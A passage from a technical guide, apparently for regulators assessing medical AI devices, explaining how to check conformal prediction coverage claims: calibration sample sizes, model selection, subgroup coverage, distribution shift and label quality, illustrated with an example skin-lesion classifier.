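The Beta distribution predicts this result without any images. For ten cases and a 90% target, the rule gives 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. Coverage is below 85% only when all ten random numbers are below 0.85, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%. The experiment is best read as a check that the formula holds for real images. A better classifier would have given shorter lists but the same spread in coverage.

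The formula gives these values for the three sample sizes:

| Calibration cases | Rank of the threshold | Average coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% | Coverage supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th | 90.9% | 19.7% | 74.1% |
| 50 | 46th | 90.2% | 11.2% | 82.6% |
| 200 | 181st | 90.0% | 1.5% | 86.3% |

The usual theorem assumes frequent recalibration, which Kladny and colleagues consider infeasible in clinics, where calibration happens once or rarely. They worry that a theorem valid for samples of any size will encourage people to calibrate on too few cases.

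This is a sound objection to using the average guarantee as evidence for one product. The average is useful to a regulator that approves hundreds of separately calibrated devices, because their coverage should be on target overall, but it is of little use to patients whose clinic bought a device whose coverage falls below the target.

A manufacturer can answer the objection with more cases or with a calibration-conditional guarantee. Kladny and colleagues accept that such guarantees address the problem, and say their criticism doesn't generally apply to methods such as *Learn then Test*. But they consider the guarantees informative only when the calibration set is very large.

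That seems too pessimistic. With 200 cases, moving the threshold from the 181st score to the 188th is enough for 90% coverage with 95% confidence. Even 29 cases are enough if the threshold is the largest score, although the lists may then be too long to be useful. The objection is stronger for rare conditions, where 200 cases may be hard to find.

### Fifty cancers and no misses

Suppose the manufacturer tests the frozen example device on 50 malignant cases that it has never used before, and the correct diagnosis is on the list every time. If the true miss rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)⁵⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

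1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%.

A perfect result on 50 cancers therefore can't support a claim that the device misses at most 5% of cancers. The manufacturer needs 59 cancers without a miss, because 0.95⁵⁸ is just above 5% and 0.95⁵⁹ is just below.

Calibration has the same limit. Zwart shows that even with the largest score as the threshold, n cases can't support an error limit below 1 − δ^(1/n) at confidence 1 − δ. His procedure returns "infeasible" if the requested limit is lower. If 5% of the lesions in the manufacturer's archive are malignant, the manufacturer will need about 1,180 cases on average to find 59 cancers. Collecting cancers separately can save effort, provided they resemble the ones the device will be used on.

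For small p, the number of trials needed is about 3/p, which is known as the "rule of three". It comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A 5% limit takes about 60 trials without a failure, a 1% limit about 300 and a 0.1% limit about 3,000. The same arithmetic leads to the very large mileage requirements for self-driving cars.

Medicine has used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. After n operations without a complication, where n is above 30, the risk could still be as high as 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug companies apply the rule "per regulatory requirements" to side effects that did not appear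 in trials, including within age and sex groups. The review warns that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. The 5.8% is the highest miss rate the data can't rule out, so an assessor shouldn't read it as an estimate of how many cancers the device misses.

The rule assumes independent trials. Five photographs of the same melanoma do not count as five cancers.

### The price of the smallest sample

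The nuclear industry uses the same numbers. Its analysts run a simulation repeatedly with varied inputs and take the largest result as a limit that should exceed 95% of possible outcomes. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), of Idaho National Laboratory, note that 59 runs are enough for 95% confidence, but that the limit tends to be far too cautious. In their test on a bell curve, it was 41% above the true 95th percentile. With 93 runs, analysts can use the second largest result instead, which cut the excess to 29% in the same test. A manufacturer that calibrates on the minimum number of cancers can similarly expect lists that are longer than necessary.

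A test with a small sample has a high chance of rejecting a good device. A device with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of detecting all 59 cancers in a test that allows no misses. A test with 181 cancers and four allowed misses gives equally strong evidence for the 5% limit, and the same device passes it 70% of the time.

A manufacturer that fails narrowly will be tempted to collect more cases. Suppose it plans to test 59 cancers, misses one, and adds 34 more to reach 93, the number at which one miss is acceptable. A device that misses exactly 5% of cancers then has two chances to pass. Its total chance of passing is 7.5% instead of 5%, so the confidence is only 92.5%, although each test looks correct on its own. If the manufacturer could keep collecting cases until the device detected 59 cancers in a row, any device that sometimes succeeds would eventually pass. The plan must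 therefore fix the number of cases and the permitted misses before testing starts, or specify a sequential method that accounts for checking the results more than once.

### Choosing a model on the calibration data

Developers often want whichever of several candidate models gives the shortest lists. If they compare the models on the calibration set and then calibrate the chosen model on the same cases, its coverage will tend to be too low. The chosen model may be better, but it may also have had unusually low scores on those cases, which would make its threshold too low for new patients.

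Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, measured the loss of coverage in simulations with a 90% target and 100 calibration cases. They picked the model with the narrowest intervals and did not correct for the selection. Average coverage was about 89% with two candidate models and between 80% and 85% with 1,600, depending on the type of data. More calibration cases reduced the loss, and coverage was about 88% with 200 candidates and 600 cases.

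They then compared the remedies on real protein data, with 400 candidate models and 500 calibration cases. Without a correction, the chosen model's intervals covered 88.1% of new cases. Data splitting, which chooses the model on half the cases and calibrates it on the other half, restored coverage to 90.2% with intervals about 6% wider. A general correction for the number of models raised coverage to 99.2% but made the intervals 46% wider. In the simulations with 100 cases, the same correction made the intervals infinite even with only two models.

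Liang and colleagues also propose a method that avoids splitting. It gave 89.9% coverage, with intervals about 5% wider than the uncorrected ones. It includes the new case in the selection and guarantees average coverage, so it doesn't directly give a confidence level for a product with one frozen model.

For a frozen device with 1,000 calibration cases, a correction can be much smaller. If the manufacturer lists ten candidate models in advance, the Bonferroni correction requires it to calibrate each one to cover at least 95% of cases with 99.5% confidence. This means using the 968th score instead of the 962nd. The manufacturer may then choose whichever model gives the shortest lists. The correction is harder to meet for rare cancers, because the manufacturer needs 104 cancers without a miss, instead of 59, to show a miss rate of at most 5% for the best of ten models.

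Manufacturers have to set a coverage target in advance, like a risk limit, unless they use confidence limits that hold for all thresholds at once. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) provides such limits, which let manufacturers adjust the target after seeing how long the lists are. For 1,000 cases, the standard limit of this kind is 3.9 percentage points below the observed coverage. The example device could then claim about 91% coverage with 95% confidence, compared with 93.8% if its makers had fixed the target in advance.

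Selection doesn't undermine the coverage guarantee if it uses data other than the calibration set. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) gives a recalibration procedure that restores coverage after a choice among several predictors, provided the selection rule doesn't depend on the calibration cases. The simplest way to meet this condition is for the manufacturer to choose the model, the score and the target using training data, and record them before opening the calibration set.

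An assessor can't rely on test results to reveal whether developers reused calibration data. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) studied systems that select cases in several stages, with the same calibration data reused at each stage. When the data are well-behaved, this reuse may not cause a detectable failure. In one constructed example, the result over 100,000 simulated calibrations was 24.4% against a target of 25%, a gap too small for any manufacturer's test to detect. The assessor therefore needs a dated plan and a record of which data the developers used for each decision.

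The required sample also grows with the number of reported measures. Zwart recommends freezing the device and using a separate audit set to estimate measures such as the share of single-answer lists and how often those lists are wrong. His exact bounds apply separately to each measure that the manufacturer named in advance. To have 95% confidence in five measures together, the manufacturer needs 99% confidence in each. Supporting a 5% limit on missed cancers then requires a sample of 90 cancers with none missed.

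### Sample sizes for an assessor

The table gives the smallest number of independent cases that supports an error limit with 95% confidence. For a claim about cancers, the assessor should count only the cancer cases.

In a test, "misses allowed" is the most errors the device can make and still pass. In calibration, it is the number of scores above the threshold, so with 59 cases and no misses allowed, the threshold is the largest score. The last column applies only to tests. All the figures assume one model and one planned analysis.

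| Misses allowed | Cases for a 10% limit | Cases for a 5% limit | Cases for a 1% limit | Chance that a device with a true error rate of 2% passes the 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 | 30% |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 | 44% |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 | 55% |
| 4 | 89 | 181 | 913 | 70% |
| 9 | 154 | 311 | 1,568 | 90% |

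## Check which people and situations the average hides

A large enough sample shows how close the example device comes to 95% coverage over all patients, but not which patients it fails. If coverage is 97% for 95% of patients and 57% for the remaining 5%, overall coverage is still 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.57 = 95%.

A group's miss rate can be much higher than the overall rate, because all the misses can fall in that group. If the overall miss rate is α and the group makes up a share π of patients, its miss rate can reach α/π. At a 95% coverage target, the miss rate can be 10% in a group with half the patients, 25% in a group with a fifth of them and 100% in a group with a twentieth. Malignant lesions are a twentieth of the example device's calibration cases, so a system that always listed every benign diagnosis and never a malignant one would have 95% coverage.

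The calibration rule doesn't prevent this. Suppose the model recognises cancer so badly that all 50 malignant cases score higher than all 950 benign ones. The threshold is the 951st smallest score, which is then the lowest score of any cancer. The device covers every benign case and one cancer, and misses the other 49, exactly the number of calibration misses the rule allows.

### Uneven coverage in skin images

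Real classifiers show a milder form of the same problem. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained five neural networks to distinguish seven skin conditions and calibrated each on ten random draws of 500 images. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other class, including melanoma, which is the opposite of what a clinic needs. A model tends to give common diagnoses higher probabilities, so those diagnoses pass a shared threshold more easily.

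*Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) also found that results on skin images varied by lesion type and body region, so these are worth checking as well as age and sex.

The average can also hide differences between short and long lists. Mehrtens and colleagues imagine a test with two possible answers and a 90% target. One system gives a correct single answer for 80% of patients, a wrong single answer for 10% and both answers for the rest. Another gives both answers for 90% of patients and a wrong single answer for 10%. Both systems have 90% coverage, but whenever the second gives only one answer, it is wrong. The earlier check of coverage by list size would reveal this problem, which matters if doctors treat a one-item list as a diagnosis.

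### Why no method can promise coverage for every patient

Patients would prefer a guarantee that holds for each of them:

P(the prediction set contains the true answer | input = x) ≥ 1 − α, for every distribution and almost every x.

For a device that reads photographs, x is the exact photograph. Vovk proved that if the exact photograph has no chance of recurring, a method can keep this promise only by listing each possible diagnosis with probability at least 1 − α, which means listing nearly every diagnosis. His proof builds on an argument in Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a version for numerical predictions, where the expected length of the interval is infinite.

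The proof compares two worlds that the manufacturer's data can't tell apart.

1. Take a photograph of a mole, and consider a set of photographs so similar to it, and so rare, that the manufacturer's labelled cases almost certainly include none of them.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical except that every lesion in this small set is a melanoma.
3. The manufacturer's data would look almost the same in both worlds, so the method would produce almost the same lists for these photographs.
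4. In the second world, the guarantee requires "melanoma" to be on the list at least 95% of the time. It must therefore be there about as often in the first world, where the lesion is a mole.
5. The same argument works for every other diagnosis, so each one must be on the list about 95% of the time.

The theorem doesn't apply if the manufacturer assumes that similar photographs have similar diagnoses, but then the guarantee is no longer distribution-free. It also doesn't apply to a system whose only inputs are, say, sex and age band, because each combination recurs and the manufacturer can collect cases for it.

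A manufacturer could make a weaker promise, such as 95% coverage in any group that makes up at least 10% of patients, whichever group someone later picks. Because all the misses could fall in one such group, the overall miss rate would have to be at most 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. The manufacturer can achieve this by raising the overall target to 99.5%. For the example device, that means using the 996th score and allowing four calibration misses instead of 49. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do much better than this crude solution. They also show that useful guarantees are possible if the manufacturer limits the promise to a sufficiently simple collection of groups, fixed in advance.

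### Calibrating by class and by group

The standard way to protect fixed groups is Mondrian calibration. The manufacturer divides the calibration cases into categories and applies the ordinary rule to each, so each category gets its own threshold. If the categories are age bands, the software looks up the threshold for the patient's age. If they are true classes, the patient's class is unknown, so the software compares the score for each candidate diagnosis with the threshold for that diagnosis. The example device would list a malignant diagnosis if its score passed the threshold from the 50 malignant cases, and a benign one if its score passed the threshold from the 950 benign cases.

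Vovk tested calibration by class on a spam filter, using 999 calibration messages and a 5% error target. Over eight runs, a single threshold gave average error rates of 3.6% for genuine email and 9.1% for spam. With a separate threshold for each class, the rates were 5.1% and 5.2%.

Calibrating separately for each category leaves a smaller sample for setting each threshold. The table shows what the maker of the example device could claim if it calibrated this way. The numbers of older and dark-skinned patients are invented.

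| Category | Calibration cases | Threshold | Average coverage over possible calibrations | Coverage supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 951st score | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| Patients over 80 | 100 | 96th score | 95.0% | 91.1% |
| Malignant lesions | 50 | 49th score | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| Patients with dark skin | 12 | None | 100%, because every list is full | No useful claim |

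Calibrating by class would rule out the device that misses 49 of 50 cancers, but the frozen device would still have a 28% chance of covering fewer than 95% of malignant lesions. Vovk advises having more than about 100 cases in the typical category.

Separate thresholds can also make the lists less useful. If cancers have high scores, the threshold for malignant diagnoses rises, and "melanoma" appears on the lists of many patients with harmless moles. When Mehrtens and colleagues sorted their seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, most prediction sets at high coverage levels contained both kinds. They ask whether a manufacturer with enough data to calibrate every group should use that data to improve the classifier instead. If "melanoma" appears on nearly every list, the classifier needs improvement, and changing the threshold won't fix it.

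### Small groups

In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined forecasts of Alzheimer's biomarkers in two cohorts of 400 and 658 people. They used two forecasting models and two coverage targets, and chose the highest-risk group for each attribute, such as age or disease severity, before looking at coverage. Overall coverage was fine, but in 57 of 68 combinations a standard method left the high-risk group more than one percentage point below the target.

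The paper's abstract attributes all 57 shortfalls to using one threshold for everyone. But its detailed results for one of the models show that calibrating by group was often worse. At a 95% target, people with two copies of the APOE4 gene variant, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's, had 95.6% coverage with the shared threshold and 57.8% with their group's own threshold.

The low figure comes from a departure from the standard rule, which gives an infinite interval at a 95% target when a group has fewer than 19 cases. Zhong and colleagues considered such an interval useless to a clinician, so their software used the largest available score instead. Average coverage is then n/(n + 1) for a group of n cases, or 90% with nine cases and 80% with four. An assessor should ask what the software does when a group is too small, because an interval that looks sensible may not have the guaranteed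 coverage.

More data fixes that problem, but it does not help when a group has larger errors than everyone else and shares their threshold. The shared threshold covered only 87.5% of visits by patients with the most severe symptoms, again at a 95% target. The researchers restored coverage to 95% by calibrating for the group separately, pooling scores from several splits of the data and using the population-wide width as a minimum. The group's intervals were then about 1.6 times as wide as the population-wide ones.

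An average over groups can hide shortfalls, just as an average over patients can. The demographic groups in this audit had no shortfall on average, but coverage was about five percentage points too low for people over 80 and up to nine points too low for people with little education. In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025), which forecast brain volumes, population-wide intervals also contained the true values too rarely for Black and Asian participants.

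Calibrating each group separately doesn't necessarily make coverage more equal. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), a shared threshold with a 90% target gave coverage between 86.7% and 92.3% across twelve groups defined by race and education. Separate thresholds raised coverage for Black college graduates, the worst-served group, to 92.5%. They also raised coverage in groups that were already above the target, so the gap between groups widened.

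### Groups that overlap

A patient can be over 80, have dark skin and have a lesion on the foot. Mondrian calibration needs categories that don't overlap, so a manufacturer would have to calibrate separately for each combination. Two sexes, four age bands, three skin types and five body sites make 120 combinations. The example device has about eight calibration cases for each, well short of the 19 needed.

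Barber and colleagues instead compute a threshold for every group to which the patient belongs and use the largest. This protects all the groups, but the lists can be much longer than necessary. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, build the threshold by adding up one adjustment for each of the patient's groups, and fit all the adjustments together. For any group G in a list of groups fixed in advance, they prove that

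1 − α ≤ coverage in G ≤ 1 − α + (number of groups)/((n + 1) × share of patients in G).

With 1,000 calibration cases and ten groups, coverage in a group containing half the patients would exceed the target by at most two percentage points. For a group containing 5% of patients, the limit is 20 points, which puts the upper bound above 100%, so it does not limit how long the lists may be. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. It covers groups defined by inputs such as age or body site, so a claim about malignant lesions still needs calibration by class.

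The goal resembles multiaccuracy in computer science, which requires a model's errors to average out to zero in each of many overlapping groups. Multicalibration is stricter because it also requires this among the members of each group who receive the same prediction. Other researchers have used multicalibration to build prediction sets whose coverage guarantees hold for many groups at once.

These methods share data between groups when setting thresholds, but a manufacturer that wants to prove coverage in a group still needs test cases from that group. *Conformance as a Distribution* calculates how many. Supporting a 5% error limit takes 59 cases without a miss. If the manufacturer samples patients in proportion to their numbers, getting 59 cases from a group that makes up 1% of patients requires a total sample of about 5,900. For ten such groups, with 95% confidence in all the claims at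 once, each group needs 104 cases and the total rises to about 10,400. Deliberately recruiting 104 patients from each group would take only 1,040, as long as those recruited resemble the rest of their group. The manufacturer would then have to reweight the results before claiming anything about patients overall.

Some methods try to avoid the need for group labels. The method in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) learns from the data which patients have similar patterns of error, without using attributes such as race. It reduced coverage gaps in experiments, but its only proven guarantee is the ordinary average one. A manufacturer using such a method still has to measure coverage in each group that matters.

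### Equal coverage or equal help

Many researchers have treated equal coverage across groups as the standard of fairness for prediction sets. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether meeting this standard leads to fair results when people use the sets. They recruited 600 people online for three tasks: recognising occupations from photographs, occupations from short biographies, and emotions from voice recordings. Each person answered 50 questions, choosing a single answer to each. Some had no help, some saw sets from a shared threshold, some saw sets calibrated separately by age group or gender, and some saw sets from a non-conformal method. The coverage target was 90%.

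The last column of the table shows how much more the odds of a correct answer improved for the most-helped group than for the least-helped one. In each cell, the first figure is for the shared threshold and the second for separate thresholds.

| Task | Coverage gap between groups, in points | Gap in average set size | Extra benefit to the most-helped group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11.4 → 2.6 | 0.75 → 3.16 | 26% → 51% |
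| Biographies | 2.7 → 0.0 | 0.03 → 0.43 | 12% → 33% |
| Voices | 3.9 → 0.6 | 0.07 → 0.71 | 1% → 28% |

In all three tasks, separate thresholds made coverage more equal but widened the gap between groups in how much the sets helped. The model did worse on some groups, so covering them as often as the others required longer sets, and people gain less from a long set than from a short one. For photographs of older people, the odds of a correct answer were 9% lower with the equalised sets than with no help, though the drop wasn't statistically significant. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set size, or the frequency of single-answer sets, instead of coverage.

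Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, repeated the comparison with language models in place of people and added a fourth task, predicting income. Separate thresholds again made the benefit more unequal in the original three tasks, but the size of the effect varied widely. For biographies, the extra benefit rose only from 6.9% to 8.1%. The paper shares two authors with the original study, so it isn't an independent replication. It advises against calibrating by demographic group and favors pooling diagnoses of similar difficulty across all groups. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) responds to the same experiment with a standard for individuals instead of groups. Roughly, changing only a protected attribute, such as race, should not change a person's prediction set.

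The experiment is good evidence that equal coverage doesn't ensure equal help. It is weaker evidence about medical devices, because the participants weren't doctors and every wrong answer counted the same. A doctor given a long list can order a biopsy, but one given a short list that omits melanoma may send the patient home. Shortening the lists for a poorly served group would make list lengths more equal across groups but would also leave out more true diagnoses.

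An assessor should require a minimum level of coverage in each important group, but not equal coverage across groups. The assessor should also ask for list lengths by group. Much longer lists for one group show that the model works less well for those patients. The manufacturer should then improve the model, or disclose the difference if it can't.

### What to fix before calibration

Before opening the calibration set, the manufacturer should write down:

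- every true class whose omission could cause serious harm, however rare it is, which for the example device means malignant lesions;
- every group that the intended use or the advertising mentions, such as children or patients with dark skin;
- every group in which there is already reason to expect larger errors, for instance because the training data contain few such patients or their lesions are hard to photograph.

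The manufacturer should list the groups in its plan before seeing the results, because otherwise it can leave out the ones that did badly. For each group, the plan should give the required coverage, the confidence, the number of cases and what the software will do if there are too few. If a problem appears in an unlisted group, the manufacturer should report it and test that group on new cases.

A coverage claim must be described as an average over all patients unless the evidence supports a separate figure for every class and group on the list. The example device's label might read: "The list contains the true diagnosis for at least 93.8% of patients overall (95% confidence). We had only 12 calibration cases from patients with dark skin, too few to give a figure for them." *Conformance as a Distribution* offers regulators the same choice for decisions that affect individuals, between paying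 for separate tests of each group and stating plainly that the guarantee is aggregate.

Doctors would use the device to help decide whether a lesion is cancer, so a label isn't enough for malignant lesions. Without an adequate coverage figure for malignant cases, the assessor should reject the coverage claim as evidence for that use, even if overall coverage is well above 95%.

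## Check whether the calibration data match actual use

Coverage figures for each class and group still apply only to patients who resemble the calibration cases. Manufacturers usually collect those cases before selling the product, often from the hospitals that supplied the training data. The product may then go to clinics with different cameras, patients and referral habits. Exchangeability can fail in several ways, and an assessor can find signs of most of them in the file.

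### A clinic with more cancers

Consider a variant of the example device that covers 80% of malignant lesions and 95.8% of benign ones. If π is the prevalence of cancer among the photographed lesions, then

overall coverage = π × 80% + (1 − π) × 95.8%.

The prevalence in the calibration set is 5%. In a referral clinic, where family doctors send patients with worrying lesions, it might be 40%. The table shows the results for 10,000 patients.

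| Setting | Cancers | Cancers missed | Benign lesions missed | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration population | 500 | 100 | 399 | 95.0% |
| Referral clinic | 4,000 | 800 | 252 | 89.5% |

The device covers each class as well as before, but overall coverage falls by 5.5 percentage points and the number of missed cancers rises eightfold. Mehrtens and colleagues produced the same kind of failure with tissue images by changing only the proportion of tumour images in the test set.

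In real data, gaps in coverage between classes can be much wider. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions of death among intensive-care patients, fewer than 11% of whom died. One model had 89.5% overall coverage but covered only 16.1% of the deaths. In a unit with 20% mortality, the same coverage rates for deaths and survivors would give overall coverage of little more than 80%.

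The assessor should compare prevalence in the calibration set with prevalence in the clinics that will use the product, and ask for overall coverage at each plausible prevalence. Calibrating each class separately removes most of the problem, because a device that covers 95% of each class covers 95% of any mixture of them.

But this works only if the lesions within each class are alike in both places. Family doctors tend to refer the moles that look like melanoma, so a referral clinic's benign cases are probably harder to classify. If coverage of benign lesions there fell to 90%, the variant device's overall coverage would be 86%.

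### New sites and new equipment

Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI*, tested a product much like the example device. They trained and calibrated a four-class classifier on images taken through dermatoscopes, the magnifying instruments dermatologists use, then ran it unchanged on smartphone photographs. Coverage fell from 90.4% to 84.2%, against a target of 90%. They calibrated each class separately, so a change in prevalence alone can't explain the drop. The images, the patients or the labelling must have differed too.

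In *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis*, Chutani and Yalavarthy (2026) tested retinal scan classifiers on collections they had not used for training. Coverage was about 92% to 93% on a collection from several makes of scanner, but two models covered only 75.4% and 85.4% of scans from a hospital in Tehran. Calibrating on local scans raised coverage there to about 95%. The hospital used the same make of scanner as one of the training collections, but had different patients, imaging protocols and labelling practices. A matching equipment list is therefore weak evidence that the data match. Chutani and Yalavarthy describe their method as providing coverage guarantees under dataset shift, but their results support this only after local calibration.

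The largest drop in coverage came in a study of kidney disease, *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026). With a 90% target, coverage was 80% to 98% on data from the original source and 22% to 25% on a demonstration sample from another hospital database.

Averages over several hospitals can hide such failures, as averages over patient groups can. Using 106,488 records from 82 hospitals, You and colleagues tried separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement. They used different hospitals for training, calibration and testing. With a neural network, the separate thresholds brought the worst-served group 1.2 percentage points closer to the target when they pooled the hospitals, but less than 0.1 point closer when they evaluated each hospital separately. Much of the apparent gain came from errors in opposite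 directions cancelling out.

The assessor should ask for coverage by site, including sites that supplied no training or calibration data. The number of sites matters as well as the number of patients. If 19 tested hospitals and one new hospital are exchangeable, and the manufacturer measures coverage the same way at each, the new hospital has at most a 5% chance of having lower coverage than all 19. With three tested hospitals, that chance can be as high as 25%.

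A good result at an outside site measures performance only at that site. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) accordingly reports coverage at new sites as an empirical result and limits its guarantee to cases exchangeable with the calibration set.

### Later time periods

Data can also change at a single site. Barber, Candès and colleagues (*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, 2022) predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years, with a coverage target of 90%. Average coverage was 85.2%, even though they updated the system after every observation. When they shuffled the same data into random order, which makes the cases exchangeable by design, coverage was 89.9%. Giving recent observations more weight raised coverage on the unshuffled data to 89.0%.

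A system that nobody updates can do far worse. *The dashboard says “perfect”* audited software that detects network attacks, calibrating it on one year's traffic and testing it on another's. The baseline model's coverage was between 14.5% and 38%, against a 90% target. Attackers deliberately change their methods, so this is a harsher test than most medical products will face.

Overall coverage can rise while coverage of an important class collapses. In an experiment on financial transactions, *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) reports that overall coverage rose from 90.1% to 93.2% over time, while coverage of illicit transactions, which the system was meant to catch, fell from 68.1% to 8.3%.

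The assessor should check when the manufacturer collected the calibration cases and whether cameras, image-processing software, diagnostic criteria or referral rules have changed since then.

### Several images per patient

A model that fails on one image of a patient is more likely to fail on others of the same patient. If some of a patient's images are in the training set and others in the calibration set, the model has in effect already trained on the calibration case, so the threshold will be too low. Shakir and colleagues warn that splitting a collection image by image can overstate how well a system generalises. The manufacturer should put all of a patient's images in the same set.

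Repeated images of the same patients within the calibration set can lower the coverage a manufacturer can claim. Suppose the example device's 1,000 calibration images came from 200 patients, with five images each, and that each patient's images all had the same score. The 951st smallest image score would belong to the 191st patient. For new patients, the manufacturer could then claim only 92.3% coverage with 95% confidence, instead of 93.8%.

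The effect is much larger for rare cancers. If a test on 50 independent cancers produces no misses, it supports a miss rate of at most 5.8%. If the 50 images came from ten patients and each patient's images always succeeded or failed together, the limit would be 25.9%. Images of the same patient are rarely that similar, so the correct limit usually lies between the two.

Patients from the same hospital can also resemble each other, as can frames from the same drive. *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling* warns that ignoring such clusters undermines validation across several centres, and proposes intervals for the results to expect at a new centre. The assessor should ask how many patients and sites each sample size includes, and whether the confidence calculation treated images as independent.

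### Cases missing from the calibration set

Manufacturers often remove blurred photographs, unusual image formats and cases on which experts disagreed. Chutani and Yalavarthy, for instance, dropped scans with rare resolutions and kept scans from the Tehran hospital only if their individual labels matched the clinician's label for the whole series. Such choices can be reasonable in research, but they leave the calibration set with easier cases than those seen in clinical practice.

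Suppose the manufacturer excluded 10% of lesions, and the device covers 95% of the rest but only 70% of the excluded ones. Coverage in use would be 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. If nobody has tested the excluded cases, the guaranteed coverage is only 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%. The assessor should look for a count of cases at each step, from the patients who first qualified to the final calibration set. Exclusions don't affect the coverage claim if the software rejects the same images in use, but the manufacturer must then report the rejections as abstentions.

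Other cases are missing because nobody established the right answer. Barber and colleagues give the example of election night, when forecasters predict results in counties that have not yet reported. Counties report at different times depending on their size and time zone, so those that have reported are not a random sample.

Dermatologists seldom biopsy a lesion that looks harmless, so a calibration set of biopsied lesions contains few melanomas that resemble ordinary moles. Those are the cancers a classifier is most likely to miss. The assessor should ask what share of eligible lesions had a confirmed diagnosis and how the other lesions differed. Following up a random sample of patients who had no biopsy would provide some of the missing evidence.

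### Users who react to the output

*Beyond P-Values* (2026) warns that clinicians who adapt to an algorithm's output can make its calibration drift faster. Doctors using the example device might photograph moles they would previously have ignored, which would change the prevalence and difficulty of the cases.

They might also stop ordering biopsies when the list contains no cancer. Suppose they biopsied only the lesions for which the variant device listed a malignant diagnosis. The device would miss 100 of every 500 cancers, and without a biopsy none of those would be correctly labeled. The clinic's records would show only the other 400 as cancers, all of them covered, so measured coverage of cancers would be 100% when the true figure was 80%.

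Data collected before anyone used the software can't reveal such effects. The assessor should find out whether any calibration or test cases came from doctors who had seen the software's output, and whether that output influenced who got a biopsy. A pilot study can avoid the second problem by giving every patient the same reference test, whatever the software displays.

### What the recorded label means

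The guarantee applies to the recorded diagnosis, which may be wrong. If a share r of the recorded diagnoses are wrong, coverage of the true diagnoses can differ from coverage of the recorded ones by up to r in either direction. For example, if 2% are wrong and coverage of the recorded diagnoses is 95%, coverage of the true ones is between 93% and 97%.

A small labelling error rate matters more for a rare class. If 1% of the example device's 950 "benign" cases were really malignant, the calibration set would contain about 9.5 unrecognised cancers along with the 50 known ones. Roughly 16% of the cancers would be left out of the figure for malignant lesions.

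*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues, 2023) points out that when experts disagree, manufacturers often calibrate on the diagnosis with the most votes, which discards the disagreement. If three of five dermatologists say "naevus" and two say "melanoma", the recorded answer is "naevus". A list that contains only "naevus" then counts as a complete success, although it leaves out the diagnosis two of the experts gave.

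The researchers measured the effect on 1,949 skin cases with 419 possible conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked the plausible diagnoses for each case, and the researchers converted these rankings into a weight for each condition. Ordinary calibration on the top-weighted diagnosis, with a target of 73%, produced lists of diagnoses that met the target for including that diagnosis. But on average the lists contained only 62% of the experts' weight.

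A manufacturer can't fix this by entering each expert's opinion as a separate case. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that several labels for one patient break exchangeability. Stutz and colleagues instead drew ten labels at random for each calibration case, in proportion to the experts' weights, and averaged the resulting p-values. This raised average coverage of expert opinion to the 73% target, but the average list grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. The proven guarantee is also weaker, at 1 − 2α, which is 46% for a 73% target. Setting aside some calibration data for a correction brings the guarantee close to the full target.

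Even the corrected lists cover the diagnosis dermatologists would give, which may differ from what a biopsy would show. The assessor should ask whether each label came from pathology, follow-up or opinion. If it came from opinion, the assessor should also ask how many experts gave one and how often they disagreed. The claim should name the reference, for example "the diagnosis chosen by most of three dermatologists".

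### How much coverage a mismatch can cost

Barber and colleagues prove a limit on the loss that holds for any kind of mismatch. Let Z be the sequence of n calibration cases followed by the new case, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with the i-th case and the new one swapped. For ordinary conformal prediction,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n + 1)) × Σ d(Z, Zⁱ),

where the sum runs over the calibration cases. Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the cases are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the formula gives the usual guarantee. If they are independent,

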